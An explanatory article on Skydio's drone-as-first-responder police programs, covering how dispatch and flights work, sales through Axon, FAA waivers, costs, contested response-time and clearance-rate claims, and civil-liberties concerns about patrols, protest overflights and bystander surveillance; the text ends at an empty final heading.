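# Skydio and drone-as-first-responder policing: adoption and civil-liberties criticism

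## How a Skydio drone answers an emergency call

Skydio is an American drone manufacturer in San Mateo, California, founded in 2014 by Adam Bry, Abraham Bachrach and Matt Donahoe. Its first product, the R1, was a $2,500 consumer drone released in 2018 that could follow, orbit and film its owner on its own, according to IEEE Spectrum's launch coverage. Skydio later turned to businesses, the military and public agencies, and it stopped selling to consumers in 2023. Police departments now fly its drones in "drone as first responder" (DFR) programs, in which a police, fire or medical agency immediately sends a drone to a call for service, usually so that it arrives before people do. A call for service is any request for help or report that an agency logs for dispatch, from a break-in to a noise complaint. Police value seeing the scene early, but civil-liberties groups, including the American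 Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, worry that drones bought for emergencies will end up watching people who aren't involved in any emergency.

The practice began in Chula Vista, California, a city south of San Diego whose police started flying drones to 911 calls in 2018. Fritz Reber, who helped build that program, retired as commander of the drone unit after 27 years in the department and then joined Skydio, where he became Head of Public Safety Integration. In an interview (McNabb, 2022, *Skydio Drones for Public Safety Fritz Reber*), he listed five problems a company had to solve before drone-as-first-responder (DFR) programs could spread: the aircraft, ground handling (landing, changing batteries), awareness of other air traffic, autonomy, and government approval. In September 2024, Skydio launched two products aimed at these problems (Skydio, 2024). One was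 a dock for its X10 drone, a weatherproof box, often on a roof, where the drone launches, lands and recharges without staff on site. The other was DFR Command, software that agencies use to launch, fly and manage their drones.

### From the 911 call to the launch

A call taker questions the caller and logs the incident in the computer-aided dispatch system (CAD), the software that dispatchers use to assign units. If the department has connected its CAD to DFR Command, the drone operator's software, the incident also appears there, including any mistake the caller made about the location. Other systems can start the process too. According to Skydio (2026), more than 25 connect to DFR Command, including gunshot detectors. A direct CAD link requires custom integration, according to the company's handbook for agencies, the *Drone as First Responder (DFR) Program Guide* (2025). Without one, staff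 have to pass addresses to the pilot by voice or by hand, which slows the response.

Next, a person decides whether to send a drone, even when a machine raised the alarm. *Skydio's Autonomy Could Change the Game for Public Safety*, in Inside Unmanned Systems, describes a shooting at one in the morning. A gunshot sensor alerts the real-time crime center, a police control room where staff watch live video alongside other data. The center relays the alert to a remote pilot, who reviews the flight parameters, approves them and launches the drone. Each department decides which calls merit a flight, and Skydio advises agencies to write those criteria into their operating procedures, along with the range of flights and the minimum battery level.

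The operator also needs a docked drone that is ready to fly. The nearest one may be charging or out on another call, or the weather may ground it. Skydio's *Dock for X10D* (2025), which covers the dock for the defense version of the aircraft, gives a wind limit of 27 mph for launch and landing and a rain limit of a quarter inch per hour for flight, which a summer downpour easily exceeds. Remote pilots need certification from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and Skydio suggests that those who answer daily calls log ten flight hours and ten launches every 30 days. It also tells agencies to keep an analyst free for busy periods, since the drone is likely to be in use then.

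### The flight

The dock's lid opens, and the drone is airborne in about 20 seconds, according to Skydio. Software then does most of the flying. David Cameron, who created the police drone program in Campbell, California, told the FAA's *Drone Debrief* that the aircraft takes "a pre-programmed route to our call." The pilot supervises and can intervene.

The X10 weighs a little under five pounds and has six navigation cameras that cover every direction and detect obstacles up to 20 meters away. Skydio lists a top speed of 45 mph (20 meters per second), but standard obstacle avoidance limits the drone to about 36 mph (16 meters per second). At that speed, it covers 20 meters in 1.25 seconds, so a remote pilot watching a video feed could hardly steer around an obstacle in time.

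Twenty meters of warning is too little to avoid a helicopter, so the drone needs another way to stay clear of crewed aircraft. The FAA usually requires operators of small drones to keep them in sight. To fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), a department needs an FAA waiver and an airspace authorization. Skydio recommends that agencies start with "shielded" flight, which stays at or below 200 feet and relies on nearby structures to keep the drone away from other aircraft. Unshielded flight up to 400 feet calls for equipment that detects other aircraft.

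A map of coverage circles doesn't show the limits of the drone's radio link. Skydio rates its direct link at 12 kilometers over open ground, but at only 1 to 2 kilometers in a city with strong interference. Direct radio alone may therefore not reach the edge of an ordinary urban patrol area, two miles (3.2 kilometers) out, and the drone has to fall back on the cellular network. Skydio (2024) introduced Connect Fusion, which combines more than one kind of link, for this reason. In a footnote on its current product page, the company says that remote piloting and continuous streaming depend on cellular connectivity.

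Battery life also limits each flight. The published flight time is 40 minutes under ideal laboratory conditions, but Skydio's *Meet the Family of Flying Robots* gives a practical figure of 30 to 32 minutes, with a typical working radius of three miles or less.

### Over the scene, and back

When the drone arrives, it can circle the location while the pilot operates the camera. Skydio sells two sensor packages for the X10. The one designed for long distances has a 48-megapixel telephoto camera with a focal length equivalent to 190 mm on a conventional camera, which gives roughly four times the magnification of the 46 mm camera beside it. The telephoto camera has a 13-degree diagonal field of view, so from 400 feet it captures an area about 73 feet wide. At full video resolution, each pixel covers about a quarter of an inch. The thermal camera has only 640 by 512 pixels, each covering more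 than four inches from the same distance. A person's shoulders span about four of those pixels, which is enough detail to find somebody hiding in a dark yard but far too little to recognize a face.

The drone streams live video to the pilot, the crime center and officers on their way. The stream is less sharp than the recording, with a maximum resolution of 720p that requires a connection faster than 5 megabits per second. Viewers with Skydio's ReadyLink tool can switch among all of an agency's live streams without involving the pilots. Officers in the field are often too busy to hold or watch a screen, and Skydio notes that a spoken description over the radio may serve them better. If the video appears to show that a person reported as suspicious has left, a supervisor may close the call without sending a car, but a bad camera angle can make that judgment wrong.

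When a drone's battery runs low, a second drone can take over before the first leaves. Skydio calls this relief on station and recommends it for serving warrants, for barricaded suspects and for following someone. The same appendix of the guide covers ways to hide the drone, which Skydio describes as meant for "more covert operations." Pilots can put the drone between the subject and the sun, keep it against trees and buildings, or fly downwind so that the noise carries away from the person below.

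Once reconnected to power, the drone uploads its files over the agency's network. Administrators choose which kinds of media to upload and whether to delete them from the aircraft's removable SD card afterward. If the agency uses Evidence.com, Axon's evidence system for police, the video passes through Skydio's cloud but isn't stored there. Until the upload finishes, the footage is on the aircraft. Skydio encrypts the internal disk but not the SD card, so someone who finds a downed drone could watch any video on the card.

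Skydio's software also logs each flight by pilot and vehicle, with telemetry showing where the aircraft went and when. After landing, the pilot fills in a report, on a form the agency can customize, about how the flight served the call. An auditor therefore relies on instrument data for the flight path and on a police employee's own account for the outcome. How long the department keeps either record depends on its own rules and state law.

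### What "autonomous" means here

A drone is autonomous at a task if it does it without a person steering from moment to moment. The task has to be named because "autonomous" covers largely unrelated abilities.

When Skydio advertises drones that "autonomously reach incidents in under 90 seconds," it means that the aircraft can follow a route to a destination and detect and avoid obstacles, such as walls, along the way. The X10 routinely does both.

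To track a subject, the operator marks them in the picture, and the software keeps the aircraft and camera on them as they move. The R1 did this in 2018 for customers who wanted to film themselves. Following someone who is running from the police is much the same engineering problem, but that person has not agreed to be filmed.

Video analysis extracts information from images, for instance by reading license plates, counting a crowd or searching hours of footage for a red pickup. A drone can reach a call without any of this. Any program that receives the stream or the stored file could do the analysis, including one from another vendor, so knowing which drone a city bought is not enough to determine whether the city analyzes its video.

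In the procedure above, people still decide whom to watch. A dispatcher or pilot picks the call, and the pilot points the camera. Gunshot sensors take over a small part of this decision by flagging a location. Better flight software does not change who decides, but it makes each decision to look easier to carry out.

### Dallas as a worked example

Dallas launched its drone program on May 20, 2026, with eight Skydio drones at fire stations and operators in the police department's crime center. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reported that each drone covers a two-mile radius and is rated to arrive in under two minutes. The day after the launch, one of the drones helped officers get a man safely off Interstate 45.

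A circle with a two-mile radius covers about 12.6 square miles, so eight cover at most about 100, and less if they overlap or extend past the city limits. Dallas has roughly 340 square miles of land, so the fleet can reach at most 30 percent of it. Covering the whole city would take more than 30 docks, because the circles must overlap to leave no gaps. The share of calls within reach is probably higher than 30 percent, because the department chose the sites using heat maps of police and fire calls.

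The arrival time is harder to square with the aircraft's own specifications. These figures assume a straight line at constant speed:

| | 36 mph, standard obstacle avoidance | 45 mph, top speed |
|---|---|---|
| Flight to the edge of the circle (2 miles) | 3 min 21 s | 2 min 41 s |
| The same, with 20 seconds to launch | 3 min 41 s | 3 min 1 s |
| Distance covered within 2 minutes, launch included | 1.0 mile | 1.2 miles |

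With obstacle avoidance on, a drone can keep the two-minute promise only within about a mile of the dock, which is a quarter of the circle's area. Two minutes may still be typical for Dallas if calls cluster around the fire stations, but drones cannot reach every call that quickly. Skydio's own figure of 90 seconds corresponds to a call about 0.7 miles from the dock, if the clock starts before the launch.

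### More drones per pilot, and a fixed wing

More docks would close the gaps, but each drone in the air usually needs its own pilot as well. In *Multi-Drone Operations*, a Skydio article, Charlton describes this arrangement as "one drone, one remote pilot, one call" and concedes that it becomes difficult when incidents overlap or a long scene needs a relief aircraft. The FAA has begun to relax it. *The BVLOS Revolution Continues* (Player and Stoltz, 2026) traces the change to September 2025, when the Las Vegas police won approval for one pilot to oversee up to four X10s. In March 2026, the FAA set up a streamlined process for other agencies. DroneXL (2026) noted that the announcement did not include the specific conditions of each waiver.

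Skydio says in a webinar that its feature that lets one pilot fly several drones is now live and reaching agencies. The company says its software keeps the aircraft apart, and it promotes the savings on pilots. *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (Lawrence, August 2026) reports Bry's view that more reliable aircraft, more autonomous flight and more specialized models could let programs grow without one operator for every drone. Although software can keep four drones from colliding, one pilot may not be able to follow four scenes properly, so an agency that saves on pilots may still need other people to watch the video.

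On September 24, 2026, Skydio (2026) unveiled the F10 Lightrunner, its first fixed-wing aircraft, and the MegaDock, which launches it without a runway or a field crew. Skydio intends the F10 for vehicle pursuits, wide searches and calls as far as twenty miles out. In *Why Drone as First Responder Needs a Fixed-Wing*, Bry argues that the popular alternative, a giant quadcopter, is wrong for missions that need high speed or hours in the air. An X10 at 36 mph would need 33 minutes to cover twenty miles, more than its practical battery life. When Skydio first showed the F10 a year earlier, Commercial UAV News (2025) reported targets of more than 80 mph and more than 90 minutes of flight. If the finished aircraft meets them, it could fly the twenty miles in 15 minutes and stay overhead for about an hour before turning back. An X10 at the edge of a Dallas circle can stay overhead for about 24 minutes,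 assuming it keeps no battery in reserve.

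## How police departments came to buy the drones, and what results they can show

In March 2021, more than 20 police agencies used Skydio drones. By November 2026, the company had more than 1,500 public-safety customers. Departments bought the drones through a company they already dealt with, while the FAA sped up its approval of remote flights and the federal government shut out cheaper Chinese models. Grants and donations covered part of the cost.

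| Date | Number | Whom it includes |
|---|---|---|
| March 2021 | More than 20 | Police agencies using Skydio drones |
| December 2025 | More than 1,000 | Public-safety agencies with Skydio aircraft |
| April 2026 | More than 1,200 | Public-safety agencies |
| November 2026 | More than 1,500 | Public-safety customers |

Skydio gave the December figure to Dronelife (2025). According to OODA Loop's *Skydio Reaches Deployment in More Than 1,000 Public Safety Agencies*, it covers agencies from the New York police to small rural ones. The April figure appears in Robotics Press' *MollySOShea* (2026). The latest comes from an announcement by Axon, Skydio's sales partner, summarized in Hupp's *Axon (NASDAQ: AXON) lines up $1.2 billion Skydio stake and distribution rights* (2026). The first figure is for police only and the later ones are for all public safety agencies, so growth among police departments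 was probably slower than the table suggests.

None of these figures counts drone-as-first-responder (DFR) programs specifically. A sheriff with one drone counts the same as the New York Police Department. Axon gave a figure more relevant to DFR when it said that over 28 million Americans, about one in twelve, live within two miles of a Skydio dock. Many of them live in the outer part of that radius, where a drone needs more than two minutes to arrive, as in Dallas.

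Skydio also publishes a much larger figure, the number of calls for service that its DFR Command software has processed. It announced a total of 10 million in February 2026 and has since raised it to more than 25 million, from over 35 connected systems. These calls are incidents that the software showed operators as "potential locations" for a drone, whether or not a drone flew.

### Selling through Axon

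In March 2021, Skydio announced that Axon, which makes Tasers and body cameras, would be the "exclusive reseller" of Skydio's products to public safety agencies worldwide (Skydio, 2021). Agencies would store drone footage with body-camera footage in Evidence.com, Axon's evidence system, and commanders and dispatchers could watch both live. In return, Skydio would offer Axon's software to its own customers.

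A Skydio sales director later described the Axon deal as the way into the police market, in an interview quoted in *Axon partnership unlocked law enforcement adoption* by Sacra, an investment research firm. Sacra says the deal worked because a department could add a drone to software it already used and trusted, instead of building a program around an unfamiliar aircraft. In 2024, the two companies followed with a joint DFR product. Commercial UAV News reported that it included technology for flying beyond visual line of sight without observers on the ground.

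On November 5, 2026, Axon announced that it would invest another $1.2 billion in Skydio, in cash and Axon stock, at a valuation of $5.2 billion before the investment. The deal adds about 20 percentage points to Axon's stake and makes Axon Skydio's exclusive distributor to public safety agencies in the United States and Canada. The companies expect to close the transactions in late 2026 and early 2027, according to SecurityInfoWatch's *Axon to Invest $1.2B in Skydio, Gain Exclusive Public Safety Distribution Rights* (2026). Page's *Axon invests $1.2B in Skydio after companies reject acquisition* (2026) reports that they also considered a full acquisition, but Skydio will stay independent and Axon's shares will carry no votes.

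Axon already had exclusive rights in 2021, and they were nominally worldwide. Under the new agreement, Skydio also becomes Axon's exclusive drone manufacturer, according to Page, a commitment that was not in the 2021 announcement. Axon will earn money from Skydio's drones both as the seller and as a large shareholder. The company selling drones to a police department may already supply its Tasers, body cameras and video storage. Having one supplier is convenient, but it weakens the department's position when any of those contracts comes up for renewal.

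### Faster permission from the FAA

From 2018 to April 2025, the FAA issued 976 waivers for drone-as-first-responder flights, about 11 a month. In the next ten months it issued more than in those seven years, almost 100 a month.

The Federal Aviation Administration had simplified its procedures. Dronelife highlights waivers that let a department fly without a visual observer on a rooftop. Previously, a department had to station someone there to watch for other aircraft, which removed much of the benefit of a drone that launches itself from a box.

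Skydio passed 1,000 agencies during this surge, which fits the idea that easier permission brought in buyers. But some departments surely decided to buy drones first and then applied for waivers. The waiver total also includes agencies that fly other companies' aircraft. Because a waiver only allows a program to start, some agencies with waivers may not have flown a drone to any calls.

### Restrictions on Chinese drones

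For years, most police drones came from DJI, a Chinese manufacturer. American public-safety agencies still use roughly 25,000 DJI drones, according to one estimate in Police1's *Leading beyond the DJI drone debate*. Officials worry that Chinese drones could be used for spying or sabotage. Florida barred its agencies from flying them between 2021 and 2023, and on December 22, 2025, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-made drones and critical components to its list of equipment that threatens national security. In effect, nobody can import or sell new models in the United States, Scientific American explained, but departments may keep flying the drones they own. Federal agencies tightened the prohibitions again in July 2026, according to *Latest FCC, DOJ, DHS Actions on Drones Indicate an Increased Focus* (Inman, Goel and colleagues, 2026). Skydio lobbied for such restrictions,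 which stood to benefit it. It spent $670,000 on lobbying in 2025, Covering Companies (2025) reported, though that total may include lobbying on other business, such as its military contracts. Marc Andreessen, whose firm invests in Skydio, called DJI "a potential surveillance platform by the Chinese Communist Party." The restrictions have left police departments with higher costs, Diaz (2026) reported for NPR in *U.S. restrictions on Chinese drones are leaving police departments in the lurch*.

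### What a program costs

A DJI Matrice 30T costs $11,500 to $13,500 and a comparable Skydio X10 costs $16,000 to $25,000, according to NationGraph, a site that covers government purchasing. Florida offered $25 million to replace drones worth more than $200 million and capped the grant at $25,000 per aircraft. The town of Port Richey paid exactly $25,000 for each of its X10s, DroneXL (2025) found. The match between the price and the cap could be a coincidence, but a seller who knows the cap has little reason to charge less. The Broward County sheriff grounded 63 DJI drones worth $300,000 and had replaced them with only three approved ones. Replacing all 63 with X10s at Port Richey's price would cost nearly $1.6 million.

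The aircraft is a small part of the cost of a DFR program. In September 2026, Newport Beach, California, approved a $4.5 million expansion of its Skydio program (Officer magazine, *Calif. City Approves $4.5M Expansion of Police Drone Program*, 2026). That would buy 180 drones at $25,000 each, far more than a city of about 85,000 people could use, so most of the money must be going to other things.

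A proposal from the police in Berkeley, California, gives a better idea of what those are. It is for DJI drones, not Skydio's, and it was still awaiting a council vote in February 2026, but docked drones of any make bring similar expenses. Maftah (2026), in *Drone as First Responder*, a critical review for the city's Police Accountability Board, lists the costs that the department disclosed:

| Item | Cost |
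|---|---|
| Drones bought outright | $44,500 |
| Lease of the first-responder system, first year | $100,000 |
| Dock installation | $15,000 |
| Training for 12 pilots | $72,000 |
| **Sum of these items** | **$231,500** |
| Lease and radar, each year after that | $277,000 |

The drones bought outright make up less than a fifth of the starting cost, and every later year costs more than the first. Maftah complains that the department left out the cost of cellular service, storage on Evidence.com, replacing the fleet after three or four years, and moving off DJI. Staff time may also add to the cost. She notes that Chula Vista first tried to run its program within existing salaries, but its council ended up approving $1.5 million a year.

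Grants and gifts help departments cover the initial cost. In February 2026, the Los Angeles police approved a $4 million private donation for Skydio systems, according to Robotics Press' *Skydio*, a company profile. But a donor who pays for the launch may not pay for the fifth year, when the department has already trained its pilots and come to rely on the drones.

### Does help arrive sooner?

Axon said in its November announcement that agencies with the Skydio system had cut priority response times by as much as 65 percent. News reports such as *Axon to become exclusive distributor of Skydio drones to police* (Roebuck, 2026) attribute the figure to Axon, which did not explain the calculation. The 65 percent is presumably the best result at any agency, so the typical reduction would be smaller.

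A response time depends on what counts as a response. Suppose officers reach an urgent call in 8 minutes and a drone gets there in 2 minutes and 48 seconds. If the drone's arrival counts as the response, the response time falls by 65 percent, even though the officers still take 8 minutes. Early video may help them a great deal, but a caller with an intruder in the house is still waiting for an officer. The same doubt applies to Oceanside, California, where a pilot program halved response times for top-priority calls, according to Police1's *Calif. police announce expansion of DFR system* (2026).

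Reported response times also depend on when timing begins. Robotics Press credits the police in Brookhaven, Georgia, with response times of about 30 seconds from eight docks. After a 20-second launch, an X10 could fly at most 200 meters in the remaining ten seconds, so either the calls were very close to a dock or timing began after the decision to launch.

Skydio reported in April 2026 that drones arrive first 71 percent of the time, and Axon reported roughly 80 percent in November. Maftah gives 74 percent for Chula Vista alone. Axon's figure covers only calls to which agencies sent a drone, and pilots can skip a call when a patrol car is already nearby. If a department handles 1,000 calls, flies to 50 of them and arrives first at 40, its drones are first at 80 percent of the calls they fly to and at 4 percent of all calls.

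Still, the claim that drones arrive faster is believable, because they fly straight over traffic. Although Maftah recommends against buying the drones, she rates faster response as "supported" and estimates that they arrive three to five minutes sooner.

### Calls closed without an officer

Skydio says that drones resolve 25 percent of calls without a patrol car, a figure that Robotics Press labels as self-reported by the company. For a department short of officers, this figure matters more than the arrival figures, because resolving calls by drone could free officers for other work.

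Whether closing calls by drone saves staff time depends on figures that Skydio's percentage leaves out. In an invented example, 1,000 drone flights close 250 calls. If each of those calls would have kept two officers busy for half an hour, the department saves 250 officer-hours. But if each flight takes up a pilot for 15 minutes, the flights use 250 pilot-hours, and the department's only gain is a better view. If one pilot could fly several drones, the flights would use fewer pilot-hours. But closing a noise complaint by drone saves no officer time if the department would never have sent a car.

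Some calls were also closed too soon. If the camera misses a person behind a van and the caller rings again an hour later, the first call still looks like a success. A department would need to count repeat calls from the same address before treating the 25 percent as a saving. Maftah found no independent audit of cost-effectiveness.

### The San Francisco comparison

Maftah's review comes from the Criminal Law & Justice Center (CLJC) at the University of California, Berkeley. According to its summary, there is "no empirical basis" for claims that the drones save staff, calm confrontations or improve safety, and the evidence that they give better views of a scene is "moderate." The review also tests whether drones help solve crimes, using San Francisco's clearance rates, the share of reported crimes that police resolve, usually by an arrest.

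The method is to compare crimes for which San Francisco often used drones with crimes for which it seldom or never did. For each crime, Maftah took the change in the clearance rate from 2023 to 2024, before the drones in her scheme, and subtracted it from the change from 2024 to 2025. If drones help, the difference should be larger for the crimes with many flights. All figures are in percentage points:

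| | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Many drone flights** | | | |
| Robbery | +3.4 | +7.1 | +3.8 |
| Assault | +4.3 | +0.6 | −3.7 |
| Burglary | +2.2 | +3.9 | +1.7 |
| Average | +3.3 | +3.9 | +0.6 |
| **Few or no drone flights** | | | |
| Rape | +0.8 | +2.5 | +1.7 |
| Arson | −1.6 | +17.9 | +19.5 |
| Larceny | +4.3 | +0.8 | −3.5 |
| Average | +1.2 | +7.1 | +5.9 |

The crimes with many flights did 5.3 points worse than the comparison group. That gap is due entirely to arson, a comparison crime whose clearance rate rose from 9.2 to 27.1 percent in a year. Without arson, the comparison group's average change is −0.9 points, and the crimes with many flights do 1.5 points better. Because the result reverses when one of the six crimes is removed, it doesn't show whether the drones helped or hurt clearance rates.

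Larceny also fits poorly in the comparison group. According to the same slides, 78 percent of San Francisco's drone missions were for property crime, which includes larceny. If many of those flights were for thefts, drones were often used on a crime in the comparison group. Citywide rates could also miss a benefit, because drones that flew to a small fraction of assaults could have helped in every one of them and barely changed the total.

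The city's website has another version of the slides, also dated February 2026, with very different numbers. In it, the crimes with many flights have an average difference of −85.7 points, against +29.7 for the others, and assault has −265.1. The assault figure is impossible for a rate that runs from 0 to 100, since even a rise of 100 points followed by a fall of 100 gives only −200. The −85.7 average is also wrong, apparently at least in part because this version labels relative changes as percentage points. For instance, arson's fall of 1.6 points, from 10.8 to 9.2, appears as 14.8 percent, which is about right as a relative change.

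Maftah calls the comparison descriptive and warns that crime types, reporting habits and prosecutors' standards could explain the gap. It is still fair to put the burden of proof on the police, since they are asking for the money. They have not shown that the drones solve more crimes, though that doesn't prove that the drones fail to do so.

### What a sound evaluation would compare

Maftah reports that no peer-reviewed study shows that police drones reduce crime, and she calls the evidence on de-escalation anecdotal. A before-and-after count from one department would add little evidence, because staffing, crime and call volumes also change for other reasons in the same months.

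A randomized trial would be the most convincing design. Dispatchers would mark each call that qualifies for a drone, and software would decide at random whether to send one. Police may reasonably object to withholding a drone from an emergency. They could limit the trial to less urgent calls, or to times when two calls qualify and only one drone is free, since one call would go without a drone anyway. A city that adds docks over several years could instead choose at random which districts get them first and compare those with the districts still waiting.

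Either way, the comparison has to include every call that qualified for a drone, even if the drone was charging or grounded by wind. Comparing only completed flights with all other calls would bring back the problem of pilots choosing favorable calls. The evaluators would record the drone's and the officer's arrival times separately. They would also need data on injuries, uses of force, arrests, repeat calls, and the hours worked by pilots and patrol officers. For clearance rates, they would follow individual cases instead of citywide averages.

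A trial would show a difference in response times within weeks. Injuries and uses of force are much rarer, and a single city might need years to record enough of them, so several departments would have to run the same trial and pool their results. Skydio's software already logs the flights, but the calls that qualified for a drone and didn't get one are in the departments' own dispatch records.

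## When emergency response becomes surveillance

In June 2026, Skydio CEO Adam Bry said on a podcast that a police drone is "like a flying body camera" and "extremely narrow and precise" (The Verge, *Skydio CEO Adam Bry on why Silicon Valley shouldn’t draw red lines*). He argued that it goes where police know there is an emergency and isn't "blanketing a city in cameras that are passively collecting." On October 30, Jay Stanley, a senior policy analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), quoted Bry's description and replied, "That's just not accurate." According to The Dispute Index's *Skydio CEO's police-drone claims challenged by ACLU's Jay Stanley* (2026), Stanley pointed to drone patrols, flights over protests and rallies, and gaps in the logs that should give each flight's purpose.

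Bry makes two claims. The first is that a drone films one place for a short time because somebody chose to send it, unlike a license plate reader, which photographs every passing car. In an essay that Skydio sponsored on the website of ICMA, an association of city and county managers, he writes that flights come from "deliberate decisions by accountable individuals." His second claim is that an emergency prompts the decision. Battery life alone makes the first claim mostly true of a single drone. Whether the second is true depends on the department, because someone there could also choose to send a drone over a peaceful march.

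Flights limited to individual calls can also add up to broad coverage. In his essay, Bry says there are roughly 250 million emergency calls a year nationwide and drones go to fewer than 1 percent of them. He asks how much safer people would be if drones went to 10, 20 or 30 percent. He told The Verge that the world would be better off if a drone went to every call by default. At 30 percent, drones would make about 75 million flights a year, or more than 200,000 a day. Even if every flight answered a real call, people in busy districts would often have a police camera overhead.

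### What happens when flying gets cheap

The ACLU made its basic argument before any police department had a DFR program. When it published *Protecting Privacy From Aerial Surveillance* (Stanley and Crump, 2011), Stanley said that the expense of helicopters and airplanes had "imposed a natural limit on aerial surveillance" and predicted that cheap flying cameras would probably "open the floodgates" (Common Dreams, 2011).

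A helicopter needs a crew and fuel for every hour in the air, so a department saves it for calls that justify the expense. Most of the cost of docked drones is fixed, so a department that has already paid for them has little financial reason not to fly them. Under the Berkeley proposal, the lease and radar would cost $277,000 a year, which is $277 per flight for 1,000 flights and about $28 per flight for 10,000. Pilots' time costs extra, but having one pilot supervise several drones would lower that cost per flight too.

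The growth in San Francisco's police drone flights is consistent with this argument. Police made about 350 flights in 2024 (about 29 a month), more than 1,100 from January to August 2025, and over 3,500 in the first five months of 2026 (about 700 a month). In *EFF to San Francisco Police* (Lipton and Hussain, 2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) objects that drone use has outpaced the department's written policy. *EFF to San Francisco Police* also reports that the drones are doing more kinds of work as well as flying more often.

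More flights don't prove more misuse, since police would also use a good tool more as it got cheaper. To tell the difference, an outsider would need to know why each drone took off. *Police Drone Data Reveals Lack of Transparency, Privacy Concerns* (Bultman, 2026) found vague and missing entries in San Francisco's flight records while the city's Police Commission was working on a more permissive policy. With records like those, neither the police nor their critics can show what share of the 3,500 flights responded to emergencies.

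### From emergencies to patrols and crowds

Mission creep is the spread of a tool from the use a city approved to other uses. Stanley described it in a 2023 white paper, *Eye-in-the-Sky Policing Needs Strict Limits*, which Abrams (2025) later gave to Oregon legislators on behalf of the state's ACLU in *Testimony in Opposition to Senate Bill 238*. By then, Chula Vista had reported more than 14,000 flights. Some went to fires and gun violence, but others went to "loud music," a "water leak" and someone "bouncing a ball against a garage." These were real calls for service but not emergencies, and "responding to calls" covers far more than Bry's examples of break-ins and missing relatives.

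Drone patrols don't start with a call. Beverly Hills was the first American city known to the ACLU to fly them. Stanley believed it was still the only one when he wrote *Autonomous Drone Patrols Start to Become a Thing* (2025), but he added a correction after colleagues told him about New York. At a press conference in November 2024, a reporter had asked the New York police whether the DFR team would also make proactive flights, and Deputy Commissioner Kaz Daughtry said yes. When there were no calls, he expected the team to fly over runners, large groups and demonstrations in the park, "just looking for anything out of the ordinary." This is hard to reconcile with narrow use, since a patrol isn't directed at a particular suspect or incident.

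Departments also fly drones over events. According to The Dispute Index's summary, Skydio says Oklahoma City's docked drones provide both emergency response and additional "overwatch" at the Oklahoma State Fair. A drone already overhead could quickly find a lost child or a fight in the crowd. But police are then watching fairgoers in case something happens, and Skydio presents this as a normal part of the service.

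Protests raise the sharpest objections. On October 18, 2025, New York police flew Skydio X10s over one of the many "No Kings" marches held that day against the Trump administration. Officers told DroneXL (2025) that six or seven drones, or perhaps eight or nine, were flying at about 200 feet without parachutes. The site's editor, Haye Kesteloo, watched them. He writes in DroneXL's *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder* (2026) that they hovered over the crowd, came down only for new batteries and returned to the same spot. He couldn't know what the pilots were looking for, but his account shows that battery life does little to limit how long police can keep drones over a crowd if they can keep replacing the batteries.

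New York police made 6,546 drone flights in the first half of 2025, according to DroneXL (2026). DroneXL also reports that police used footage from the October march to identify and arrest protesters. Whether those arrests support the critics depends on the charges, because the ACLU accepts using video to identify people who broke the law but objects to using it to identify people who only attended.

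For The Intercept's *LAPD Deployed Drones to Spy on No Kings Protest* (2026), the flight-data researcher John Wiseman used records that Los Angeles police and Skydio had made public. They show at least 31 drone launches for a January 31, 2026, protest against immigration raids, and 32 for a "No Kings" protest on March 28. That day, drones circled from 2 p.m. to 9 p.m. If each flight used a full battery of about 30 minutes, an average of two drones were overhead throughout. Nine flights began before 5:30 p.m., when police ordered the crowd to leave. Police arrested 75 people, 74 of them for not leaving.

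Lieutenant Matthew Jacobs of the Los Angeles police answered that the drones were "looking for specific people" and that "we're not taping First Amendment activity." He said that 99 percent of the time, commanders request a drone because of a crime in progress, such as vandalism or rock throwing. The nine early flights don't disprove this, because those crimes can also happen in the afternoon. But Jacobs also said the department sometimes "wants to see how big a crowd is," which has nothing to do with a crime. He wouldn't discuss the reasons for particular flights.

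The Texas Department of Public Safety released a spreadsheet of its drone flights over "No Kings" events, which listed the purpose of most flights as security at a large public event. Dronelife counted 15 flights by DJI Mavics and one by a Skydio X10. The department said it would keep images for a year and wouldn't use them to identify or investigate anyone. Los Angeles, by contrast, keeps recorded footage indefinitely. Departments with similar equipment thus treat marchers very differently, and the DJI flights show that protest surveillance isn't limited to Skydio's customers.

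### The people under the flight path

Even a drone flying to a real emergency passes over people who have nothing to do with that emergency. EFF gives the example of a vandalism call, where the drone may film everyone between the dock and the broken window. An X10 at 400 feet with its wider zoom camera pointed straight down sees a strip of ground about 300 feet wide, which covers roughly 70 acres over a two-mile flight. In a city with 5,000 residents per square mile, more than 500 people live in that strip, although most would be indoors or elsewhere when the drone passed.

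A department can avoid much of this surveillance by keeping the camera on the horizon, or not recording, until the drone arrives. Neither precaution helps if the pilot then points the camera at the wrong person. According to EFF, leaked San Francisco police footage shows that drones could watch innocent people for minutes without their noticing.

The cameras are good enough for this to matter, but the advertised distances need careful interpretation. The Intercept repeats Skydio's claims that the X10 can read a license plate from 800 feet and "identify" a person from more than 2,500. At full video resolution, a face at 2,500 feet would be about four pixels wide, which is far too few to recognize someone. Skydio may be using "identify" in a technical sense, such as telling a person with a rifle from one with a rake. At 400 feet, the same face would be about 25 pixels wide, and if the person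 looked up, someone who knew them might well recognize them.

*The Age of the Drone Police Is Here* (2024), by Dhruv Mehrotra and Jesse Marx of WIRED, is the best-known study of who lives under the flights. They collected records of nearly 10,000 Chula Vista flights from July 2021 to September 2023, with more than 22 million coordinates, enough to trace a drone's path block by block. They compared those paths with census data and found that poorer residents were exposed to the drones far more than richer ones. About one flight in ten had no stated purpose and no emergency call that they could match to it. Chula Vista flew mainly DJI aircraft in that period, so the findings concern how a DFR program works rather than Skydio's drones.

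Police send drones in response to calls, so a neighborhood that calls twice as often will see about twice as many drones, and its residents may be glad of the quick response. Comparing flights per call across neighborhoods would be a fairer test of bias. Equal rates would suggest that pilots weren't singling out poor areas. But a family that never calls the police and lives between a drone dock and a busy street would still have drones flying overhead to answer other people's calls.

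Stanley expects the burden of drone surveillance to fall first on low-income areas. His 2023 white paper cites communities of color in Los Angeles that have lived under police helicopters for years and found them physically and psychologically harmful. Drones are quieter than helicopters, but a city can afford many more of them.

### Whether drones keep people away from protests

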